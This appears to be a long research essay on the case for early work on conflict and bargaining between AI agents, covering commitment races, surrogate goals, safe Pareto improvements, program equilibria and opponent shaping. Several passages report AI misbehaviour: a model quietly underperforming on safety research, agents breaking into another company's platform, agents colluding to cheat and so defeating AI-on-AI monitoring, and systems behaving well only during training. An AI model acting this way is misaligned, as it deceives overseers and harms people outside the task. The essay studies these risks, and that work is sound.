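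Ord recommends that society hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. But he thinks the people already working on AI risk may have hedged too much and neglected projects that take five years or more. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have a real impact. He put the chance of TAI arriving within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If the chance were one in two, it would keep half. The book might still be its author's best option, since Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

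This advice works best for a community, where one person can spend a decade founding a research field while another tests the latest models, each choosing the work that suits them. Ord also warns that the longer TAI takes, the less the world will look like today's. By 2035 other companies might lead the industry, China might have overtaken the United States in chips, and the public might demand rules that seem impossible now. This uncertainty counts against long cooperation research projects that depend on the goodwill of particular companies or officials.

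In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he wanted most direct research to come later. By 2026 he thought AI safety and governance were probably more neglected than they would be in future. This neglect makes direct work more valuable now, which can outweigh the risk that a slower project finishes too late. The two positions are compatible, because twelve years of the earlier plan have passed and the systems to study are now much easier to see.

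Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) put more weight on early dates in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They consider it plausible that very capable AI will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that the company could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They concentrate on methods that fit the way developers already train and run models, and leave out foundational research that might take years, although they accept that it could make AI safer in the end.

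That rule is sensible for a company that might have to act at short notice, but it would be a poor one for everyone to follow. The paper also leaves out "structural risks", which are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Most cooperation failures fall into this group. Shah and colleagues explain that such risks often need solutions designed for each case, including new norms and institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. Some of the paper's methods would still help, since a government can regulate AI behaviour more precisely if developers know how to train models to meet its rules.

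Parts of cooperation research could also follow the anytime approach. Within months, researchers could test whether current agents carry out threats, and companies could make agents ask a person before taking any drastic step in a dispute. Rival governments could not reach an agreement that quickly, so an emergency plan cannot depend on negotiating one.

RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends prioritizing investments that are useful whether TAI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different kind of technology. Its examples for governments include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. Governments should separate out measures that make sense only for certain arrival dates, and state those dates.

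The review also examines the common argument that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too soon. If TAI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, while if it arrives in 2050, the expertise built in the meantime will still be useful. But money spent on speculative risks can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from competition. The review adds that the argument can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always name a catastrophe that the next measure might prevent. The same objection applies to the weaker version of Clifton's argument. High stakes can justify some research on cooperation failures, but they don't determine how much to do or which projects to fund.

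The review suggests watching for signs that it is time to change plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or largely automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against tying automatic responses to these signs, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically. Redwood Research found that AI can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check, which suggests that the first sign has at least partly appeared. A more useful sign for cooperation researchers might be companies or governments letting AI systems negotiate binding agreements on their behalf, since that would show which forms of bargaining need attention first.

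An investment that helps in every scenario is not always the best one. Suppose a forum for rival governments has a 30% chance of preventing a disaster whatever form TAI takes, while a protocol for AI agents has an 80% chance if such agents become powerful by 2030 and a 10% chance otherwise. If the probability of powerful agents by 2030 is 25%, the protocol's overall chance is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%, slightly worse than the forum's. If the probability is 40%, the protocol's chance rises to 38%, which makes it the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show why preferring flexible investments does not remove the need for forecasting. Even according to the review, many of its recommended preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. It recommends that governments start immediately with those they can finish quickly.

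## Whether the work can be left to later researchers or to AI systems

The case for starting now is weaker if others will do the work better later anyway. Later researchers will know what the systems look like, and AI may soon do research faster than any person can. Advanced systems may also be clever enough to settle their own disputes. Some critics doubt that the research would help, because it could make threats more effective, or because a system that ignores its operators would also ignore cooperation research.

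### Studying systems that do not exist yet

The economist Robin Hanson, among others, has argued for waiting until the designs of advanced AI are visible. Engineers learn a lot about safety by watching real machines fail, which they can't do until the machines exist. Someone studying balloons in 1800 would have learned nothing about why a wing stalls. Ord's point about nearsightedness applies especially to cooperation failures, because the way AI agents bargain can depend on details as small as how much price history they see.

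People who do this research accept part of the objection. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plan for studying changes to bargaining that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. The plan includes tests on current models, but DiGiovanni admits that it is unclear how well the results will transfer to future ones. When the plan was posted on the forum LessWrong as *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a reader asked why such tests would be relevant at all. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones. However, the fact that researchers commonly use this method doesn't show that it works.

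A better reply is that some causes of conflict don't depend on how a system works inside. A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to attack now, whether it relies on generals, chatbots or some future technology. But this reply applies to little beyond the general theory. Even that theory assumes that the parties choose rationally, and Clifton warned in 2020 that systems trained by evolutionary methods might instead follow a complicated set of rules of thumb.

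The objection is also weaker than it used to be, because companies now sell AI agents that send email and spend money. Anyone who wanted to see a design before starting can study these. They may be the wrong design if TAI is decades away, but if TAI is close, waiting to learn more about its design would use up most of the time left before it arrives.

### Handing the research to AI

In 2020, the idea that AI could do this research was speculative. Since then, AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, and METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If AI assistants can soon do a year of a researcher's work in a few weeks, the research people do now will hardly matter.

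The strength of this objection depends on when the work is needed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten researchers start in January 2026, and from January 2028 AI makes each of them 20 times as productive. By the end of 2030 they have done the equivalent of 620 researcher-years of work, about 3% of it before 2028. But if a company makes an irreversible decision about how its systems bargain at the end of March 2028, the total by then is 70 researcher-years, 29% of it from before 2028. If the company decides in 2027, it can draw only on work done without the AI speedup.

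So the objection holds for any question that can wait until well after AI can help. On this basis, DiGiovanni's agenda concentrates on mistakes that early systems or their developers might make before AI can help, and leaves some questions to future AI assistants, such as how an AI's views about what makes a decision rational would affect its willingness to accept a deal.

AI may also be slower to help with bargaining theory than with mathematics. AI does best on tasks that are easy to check, and no program can verify an argument about rational bargaining the way it can verify a mathematical proof. DiGiovanni reports that models helped with some conceptual tasks but were mostly poor at this kind of reasoning, even when given a lot of background. The report is informal and dates from April 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so it is weak evidence about how long the weakness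 will last.

The difficulty of checking could last longer. DiGiovanni's forum post, which draws on Joe Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research, describes two possible bottlenecks. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, and AI may lack the training data and tedious preparation it would need to do the work well. The Center is developing a benchmark to find out which tasks it can hand over to AI completely and at which steps a person should check the rest. For now it plans to keep the benchmark private, because a company could train models to do well on it and improve their conceptual reasoning in general. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models did worse on some safety research without disclosing it, which is another reason to build such checks before relying on AI for the work.

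### When capable systems would still fight

A more ambitious objection is that nobody needs to do the research, because AI systems capable of fighting a catastrophic war will also be able to avoid it. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, calls the underlying idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". War wastes resources, so two very intelligent systems should be able to find a settlement that both prefer.

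Game theory gives this hypothesis some support. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* cites a result by Kalai and colleagues about players who know everything relevant about each other. If these players can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone, and none would gain by deviating.

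Secrets need not prevent a deal either. Suppose a country wants to prove its military strength but can't risk revealing the design of a secret weapon. Two AI systems in that position could each copy itself, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only what the bargain requires. Clifton and DiGiovanni proved that an efficient outcome is always available to agents that can disclose information conditionally and hold each other to the conditions.

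Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, worked out what has to be true for earlier human work to change the result. They give two conditions, each of which can hold in two ways:

- **AI systems won't always avoid costly conflict by themselves.** Either some of them don't find conflict costly, or systems able to start a conflict are not always able to avoid it.
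- **Alignment doesn't make the work redundant.** Either systems that try to do what their overseers want can still get into conflicts those overseers would reject on reflection, or people can make conflict less likely even among systems that don't.

A system might not see conflict as harmful to itself if it is spiteful, meaning it values harm to its rival, or if it would rather punish a rival forever than accept a worse deal. Clifton thinks the extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite also makes agreement harder. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, war was worth 45 to country A and 25 to country B, which left 30 to bargain over. If each country also counted every unit the other received as a loss of half a unit, A would accept no less than 55 and B no less than 35. Only 10 would be left to bargain over, so a small disagreement about the odds of winning could cause a war.

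Systems might be unable to avoid a conflict even when they do consider it harmful, and this possibility deserves more weight. The table lists the main causes and what a capable system could do about each.

| Cause of conflict | Possible solution | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Let the rival inspect a copy | The rival may be unable to tell whether the copy is genuine |
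| Promises nobody can rely on | Jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty | Building it takes time, during which a rival could get ahead |
| Demands that add up to more than the whole | Agree on a second round of bargaining if the first one fails | Each side may have fixed its demands before dealing with the other |

Clifton adds that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival or design a successor. In that case, early systems would be little better than people at solving these problems. The events of 2026 fit this order, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform while methods for proving to a rival what an AI system will do are still largely theoretical. The risk is concentrated in the years before AI systems mature, though the super-cooperative hypothesis may well be right about mature systems.

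### Commitment races

Even perfect honesty and unbreakable promises would not solve the last problem in the table. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units, and each can bind itself to demand either 40 or 60 before it sees the other's demand. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing.

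Let q be the chance that the other system demands 60. The expected results are then

demand 60: 60 × (1 − q)

demand 40: 50 × (1 − q) + 40 × q

Demanding 60 is better whenever q, the chance that the other system will be greedy, is below 0.2. If each system thinks this chance is only 10%, each will demand 60 and they will fight, even though each made the best choice given its beliefs. Being better at keeping promises would make things worse, because neither could back down afterwards.

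In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this creates pressure to commit early. He considered agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They are "bullies", because they make any threat that is likely to benefit them, and "cowards", because they give in to any threat when resisting would leave them worse off. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other. All of them would gain from learning more before committing, but each gains from committing sooner, so they may commit while they know very little.

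The race depends on whether a system commits before or after it learns of the other's commitment, not on clock time, so two systems that have never met can still be racing. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two systems each resolve early to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later the systems meet and find that their definitions differ, and their commitments lock them into a war.

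Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but that may not hold for AI systems. Kokotajlo argued that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, so they would have less reason to hold back.

Yudkowsky has proposed a solution. Suppose two players must divide $10, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, the first player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 therefore earns the other player slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. If everyone expected this response, nobody would gain by committing to a greedy demand.

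DiGiovanni objected in the LessWrong discussion that the other side may have committed before it knew about this policy, betting that it would meet someone more willing to concede. The policy also causes slightly more than one negotiation in six to break down when the other side sincerely holds a different idea of fairness, which is tolerable when two people are dividing $10 but not when two nuclear powers are dividing a continent.

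Others have found the problem harder than it first looked. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by refusing to model its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. One writer's change of mind is weak evidence against the idea that any intelligent system would see the answer at once. Kokotajlo was himself unsure whether commitment races would be a big problem, and the argument is a much better reason to study them carefully than to predict war.

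### How early choices could become permanent

It would be safe to leave bargaining to later AI systems if they could undo whatever earlier systems did, but cooperation researchers worry that three kinds of early choice might be hard to undo.

Training could make systems spiteful. Suppose an action lowers a system's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. Rewarding systems for their own scores discourages that action, but keeping whichever system beats the other encourages it, because the system gains 2 points on its rival. Clifton compares this to evolution, which can favour spite for similar reasons. Developers can normally retrain a system that behaves badly, but if it comes to understand its training well enough to behave only as well as it must, further training may change its behaviour without changing its goals.

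Transparency could be difficult to add later. If companies first build AI systems that others cannot inspect, because such systems are quicker to build, those systems may have to design more transparent successors before they can trust each other. A system that spent time on this could fall behind a rival that did not, so each might put it off even if both would be better off with systems they could inspect.

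A rule about bargaining could have unintended effects. DiGiovanni imagines a developer who, as a seemingly prudent safeguard, forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. Surrogate goals, a proposal for diverting threats towards something harmless, require such a change. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never use that defence. The developer could easily have included an exception for this case. But the defence may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so even with the exception, the AI might adopt it too late.

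Forethought's *Better Futures* predicts that early choices in general will soon start to have persistent effects. It lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad commitment, but it would also make a good one less reassuring to a rival that fears an attack after the commitment expires.

All of this evidence consists of scenarios. Nobody has seen an AI system miss a good bargain because of a choice its developers made years before, and companies replace their models so often that most training mistakes should disappear with the next release. The danger is greatest for choices meant to be irreversible, such as a system binding its successors. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI will probably adopt good bargaining methods without outside help, but not that this is overwhelmingly likely. If it would do so nine times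 in ten, research could remove at most the remaining tenth of the risk. That could justify a small research programme if the stakes are as high as Clifton supposes, but it gives little reason to expect large effects.

### Better promises and better threats

Some of this research could do harm, because methods that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Clifton accepts that slightly improving the ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfecting that ability would remove some causes of conflict.

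In the threat game from the 2020 agenda, a threat that works destroys nothing, but carrying one out leaves the two sides 12 units worse off in total. Suppose there are 100 encounters. If nobody believes threats, nobody makes them, and nothing is lost. If better technology makes threats believable enough that parties make them in 50 encounters, and targets give in 80% of the time, the threateners carry out the other ten threats and destroy 120 units. If threats became so convincing that every target gave in, the total loss would fall back to zero, though the targets would be poorer. The numbers are invented, but they show that partial progress in making threats believable can be worse than none.

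Human societies deal with this by enforcing some commitments but not others. Clifton pointed out in 2020 that people can ask a court to enforce a contract, but the law typically doesn't let someone ask to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat. Researchers could likewise focus on commitments that help only with cooperation. The methods in DiGiovanni's agenda aim to reduce the damage from a failed negotiation without changing what each side demands, so they shouldn't make either side greedier or easier to exploit.

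The agenda acknowledges a gap in that protection. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and similarly, a system that expects a failed negotiation to do less damage might ask for more. A rival that foresaw this could refuse to take part. DiGiovanni is still working out which guarantees would satisfy a rival. The forum version of the agenda adds that a company trying to prevent bad commitments might make its systems delay good ones too long.

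Better cooperation between AI systems could also harm people. The field of cooperative AI tries to help agents achieve their goals together without changing those goals, so it would help two sellers fix prices as readily as it would help two states avoid a war. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another also relies on the two not colluding. Clifton and colleagues mention collusion only in a footnote and leave its analysis to others, although they say it should affect any overall judgement of the research. Leaving it to others is harder to defend now than it was in 2022, because pricing agents have since colluded in experiments and OpenAI's agents have worked together to cheat in one incident. Research on when agents should refuse to cooperate would reduce this risk, as would choosing methods that people can monitor.

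### Effects nobody has thought of

Researchers can name these harms, but in a 2025 essay series on "unawareness", DiGiovanni raised a deeper doubt about trying to improve the world impartially over the very long run. Most of an action's large effects may be ones that people have never imagined or can describe only vaguely. Someone who adds up the effects they know about may therefore have no idea whether the true total is positive or negative.

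Suppose researchers estimate that a project's foreseeable effects are worth +5, and that its unforeseen effects could be worth anything from −20 to +20. The total then lies between −15 and +25. The researchers would need a reason to assume that the unforeseen effects are equally likely to be good or bad, so that they cancel out and leave +5. Not knowing what those effects are isn't a reason, and choosing the midpoint of a range may be as arbitrary as choosing any other point in it.

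One reply is that people have to act on their best estimate, however poor, because even someone who refuses to give the unforeseen effects any value still makes a choice, and that choice implies an estimate. This reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since a person can choose without good grounds for the implied estimate.

A more practical reply is to look for effects that don't depend on distant consequences. If two companies' agents can settle a dispute without shutting down a power grid, the people who keep their electricity are better off, whatever happens in a thousand years. This reply works well for research with near-term benefits, but it gives much less support to Clifton's argument, which depends on very large stakes that mostly lie far in the future.

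The doubt also applies to the alternatives, since nobody can foresee all the effects of alignment research, stopping AI development or doing nothing. It therefore gives no reason to prefer any of these to cooperation research. But it could undermine the argument that enormous stakes create a duty to act, because larger stakes make the unforeseen effects larger too. Ten months after the essays began to appear, DiGiovanni responded in practice by publishing an agenda built around methods chosen for having few side effects. Such methods avoid some known ways of doing harm, but they can't rule out unknown ones.

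### Whether alignment should come first

Many people in AI safety would give this research lower priority than alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what their overseers want. They argue that cooperation research is useless if alignment fails, because a misaligned system won't care what people recommend. If alignment succeeds, they think the research is unnecessary, because an aligned system will want to avoid any conflict its overseers would regret and can do the research itself. A reader of the 2026 agenda added that too few people work on the conceptual side of alignment to spare any for topics like this.

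Clifton and colleagues dispute both halves of this argument. An aligned system can still make an irreversible mistake. Its architecture might prevent it from making believable promises, or it might misunderstand what its overseers want after a catastrophe has left them unable to correct it. It might also unintentionally change their preferences, for instance by how it presents their options. Consulting the overseers would prevent many of these mistakes, but they may understand bargaining no better than the system does. Clifton suggests writing them a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. This is the stronger half of the reply because it requires only that well-meaning people act with some haste or ignorance.

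The answer for misaligned systems is more speculative. People could not teach such a system a subtle bargaining method, but they might keep it from becoming spiteful or fond of risk if they changed its training early enough, before it learned to behave well only because it was being trained. They would not have to predict its eventual goals, because a system that had never gained from harming others should be less likely to want to harm them, whatever its goals turned out to be.

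How much that is worth depends on what one thinks would follow. If misaligned AI had already killed everyone, many people would care little whether it then fought other AI systems. It would matter a great deal to people whose priority is preventing suffering on a vast scale, because a conflict between such systems could produce an outcome worse than extinction. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that the case for their work seems stronger for those people.

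*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* defends the opposite ranking, arguing that systems aligned with particular people will inherit those people's conflicts. It recommends building society's ways of resolving disputes, such as those in American law, into AI itself. In this view, work on making AI obey its users is a distraction or even an obstacle. The premise is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, because developers who can't get a system to follow its user's instructions will probably also struggle to make it follow the law.

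An extra researcher may do more good working on conflict between aligned systems than on alignment, even if alignment is the larger problem. Suppose misalignment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and 1,000 people working on it, while conflict between aligned systems has a 2% chance and 20 people. With the diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, the value of an extra researcher is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. That gives 0.02 for alignment and 0.1 for conflict, so the extra researcher does five times as much good working on conflict. If progress on conflict is five times harder, the two are equal. These figures are invented too, and Clifton and colleagues expect real disagreements to be about quantities like these: how likely each kind of conflict is, how much damage it would do, and how far research could reduce it.

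## What early cooperation research has produced

Clifton wrote mostly about powerful agents with general abilities and expansive goals. The agents that companies later sold run on large language models, which few early cooperation researchers had in mind. These agents are therefore a reasonable test of whether research begun before anyone knew what form AI would take could stay useful.

### Programs that read each other

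In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. The programs are in program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both players get 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1. Cooperation is therefore stable without courts, reputations or future dealings.

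This program is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. Later designs look at what the other program does. One searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Another cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response and copies it. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a 10% chance of stopping at each level and ends in cooperation. A program that always defects would get 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 against this design, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

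With three players, the simulation method starts a growing number of simulations, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares to a hydra. Each program has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 new ones on average.

These designs suit ordinary software, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which another agent can't read like a short program. The 2024 paper suggests that the "programs" could instead be prompts written by people and interpreted by models. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

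Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write ordinary Python programs to play games for them. They first tested whether models could understand such programs by asking whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels.

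An error rate of one in six would still be alarming in a negotiation between states. The question was also easier than the one a negotiator would face, because a program that planned to defect in the eleventh round would count as cooperative.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other, then rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving, and some to deceive where it helped. The honest agents lost only moderate amounts to the others. The researchers then simulated evolution, in which higher-scoring types became more common. Honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their score took over the whole population.

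The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. In a repeated game, a simple strategy that copies the opponent's last move can sustain cooperation without reading any code. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can write sensible strategies than it is that reading code leads to cooperation. A game played only once would better test the effect of reading code.

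### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make failed threats harmless. Tobias Baumann proposed them in 2017 for AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's business leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

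Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales and his agent gives in to 60% of threats. If Alice makes ten threats, six succeed and she carries out the other four, spending $400 and costing Bob $2,000. If she threatens to burn money instead, she still succeeds six times and loses $400 on the other four, but those four cost Bob nothing. Her threats work as well as before, so she has no reason to object, as she would if Bob's agent refused to give in to any threat.

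The agent has to care about burnt money and the advertisements almost equally. Alice will go back to advertisements if it cares less about burnt money, and she can demand more if it cares much more. If it cares exactly equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so DiGiovanni recommends making the agent care very slightly more about burnt money. Alice must also believe that the agent really has this surrogate goal.

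Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving a surrogate goal to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled each model's response 20 times. Ideally, a model would give in to both threats equally often. It should also behave normally without a threat, so the researchers added 1,216 situations in which money might burn for some other reason.

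| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explain surrogate goals in a prompt, with no written reasoning | Poorly | More than 10 percentage points |
| The same prompt, with written reasoning | Poorly | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tune the model on example responses | Best | About 9 points |
| Detect the threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond, in three separate prompts | Almost as well as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

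The three-step method has few side effects because the model that makes the final decision is never given the surrogate goal. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model answers the original question as usual. But the method depends on each step working, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also had to change the models' ordinary behaviour before the test could begin. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions not to give in to pointless ones. Baumann's proposal assumes an agent that already responds sensibly to threats, which these models did not reliably do.

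The experiment covers only half of the proposal, because it tests how the target responds but not whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change the threat. The models are also old, since the researchers fine-tuned them in April 2024, two years before publishing.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which leave no party worse off however the bargaining would have gone. These improvements are useful when the parties disagree about what would happen without a deal. In Chicken, for example, each driver may expect the other to swerve, so neither will accept a compromise.

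*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, after both have committed to what they will do for each pair of answers.

| Answers | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
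| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that player 2 would normally never use. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0, which is always worse for player 2 than swerving. But if the answers are "Dare, Swerve", player 2 can concede and player 1 can transfer 3 back, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "Dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each player's expected payoff is then −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2.

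Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. Anyone who would have dared in ordinary Chicken has just as much reason to write "Dare". No pair of answers leaves either player worse off, so both can accept the agreement without settling who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such improvements become much more common in randomly generated games when players can make side payments. If players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game where one player's gain is not always the other's loss. These results concern games in general, and the researchers did not test them on AI systems.

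The theory assumes that players treat two games with the same incentives in the same way, but language models may not. Rehm's fishing agents, for example, voted very differently after one sentence of their prompt changed. A model that sensitive to wording might dare more often in the written game than on the road, and could then be worse off with the agreement than without it. Researchers could measure this by giving current models both versions of a game.

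In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied whether players who submit programs would each choose to take part. In a related example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one AI demands half of a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree in advance to fight without the device if bargaining fails, which would make the war less destructive.

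They might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original bargaining problem. The 2025 paper gives conditions under which they can avoid this, but those conditions include assumptions about what each party believes and can verify that DiGiovanni still wants to relax. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who decides which game others will play, such as a regulator writing rules for a market of AI agents.

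### Learning from how others learn

Machine learning researchers approached cooperation through training. An ordinary learning agent treats other players as a fixed part of its environment, even if they are learning too. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which takes the other player's next change into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine the two players' behaviour, and V₁ is player 1's expected payoff, then

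ordinary learner: adjust θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: adjust θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the change player 2 is about to make, which depends partly on what player 1 does. Player 1 may learn to return cooperation and punish defection, because this teaches player 2 to cooperate.

LOLA was designed for small reinforcement learning agents, and it has to assume how the other player learns. Later methods dropped some of its requirements. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one called Advantage Alignment, published by Duque and colleagues in 2025. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. With two players, the method scores an action roughly as

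own advantage + b × (own past advantages) × (other player's advantage)

where b is a positive constant. Suppose b is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 1 but gains the other player 3. If past dealings have gone well for the agent, with advantages adding up to 2, the score is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training encourages the action. If they add up to −2, the score is −4, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well and to retaliate when they have not.

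*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The model plays several episodes against opponents that update their weights after each one. It has no direct access to those updates, but it can learn how its behaviour changes its opponents' behaviour from a written summary of past moves.

Commercial agents rarely fit this set-up because companies usually retrain models between releases rather than after each negotiation. An agent that keeps notes on past dealings might adapt in a similar way without changing its weights. Methods that can teach a rival to cooperate can also teach it to give in, so Clifton's worry about better threats applies to them as much as to commitment devices.

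### Test suites

DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, tests whether reinforcement learning agents that learned to cooperate with their training partners can also cooperate with unfamiliar ones. It places the agents together in simple visual worlds, some with shared resources. The test uses new partners because an agent might do well with copies of itself merely by having learned the same habits.

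Language models usually take text as input, and their training already includes a lot of information about people, so researchers have mostly built new games for them. These include GovSim's fishery and Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that tests whether models can find cooperative solutions. Researchers still need to test agents with unfamiliar partners, because CoopEval found that cooperation fell when partners kept changing.

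The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether language models make irreversible commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. DiGiovanni plans to move from conversations to negotiations between agents and then to more realistic simulations. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says it has published a brief report on its first tests.

### How the field grew

Eleven months after Clifton's agenda, Allan Dafoe and colleagues published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". It presented cooperation as a research field of its own and covered how AI systems understand others, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021. The foundation helped fund Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments and the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on spite, and its first *Fellows' Spotlight* seminar was about safe Pareto improvements.

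The field is still fairly small, and the same researchers appear on several papers. Clifton co-authored the surrogate goals experiment, the 2025 paper on program games and the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. When the people who began a project keep working on it, that is weak evidence that it is useful. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work is somewhat better evidence, because they work at a university and chose to build on Tennenholtz's idea once models could write code.

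Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he gives reasons to doubt that AI will become good at cooperating without special effort. People have similar bodies and desires and can often read each other's faces, and rival democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems could have much stranger goals. Most people would not bet everything they own on a coin toss, but an AI might.

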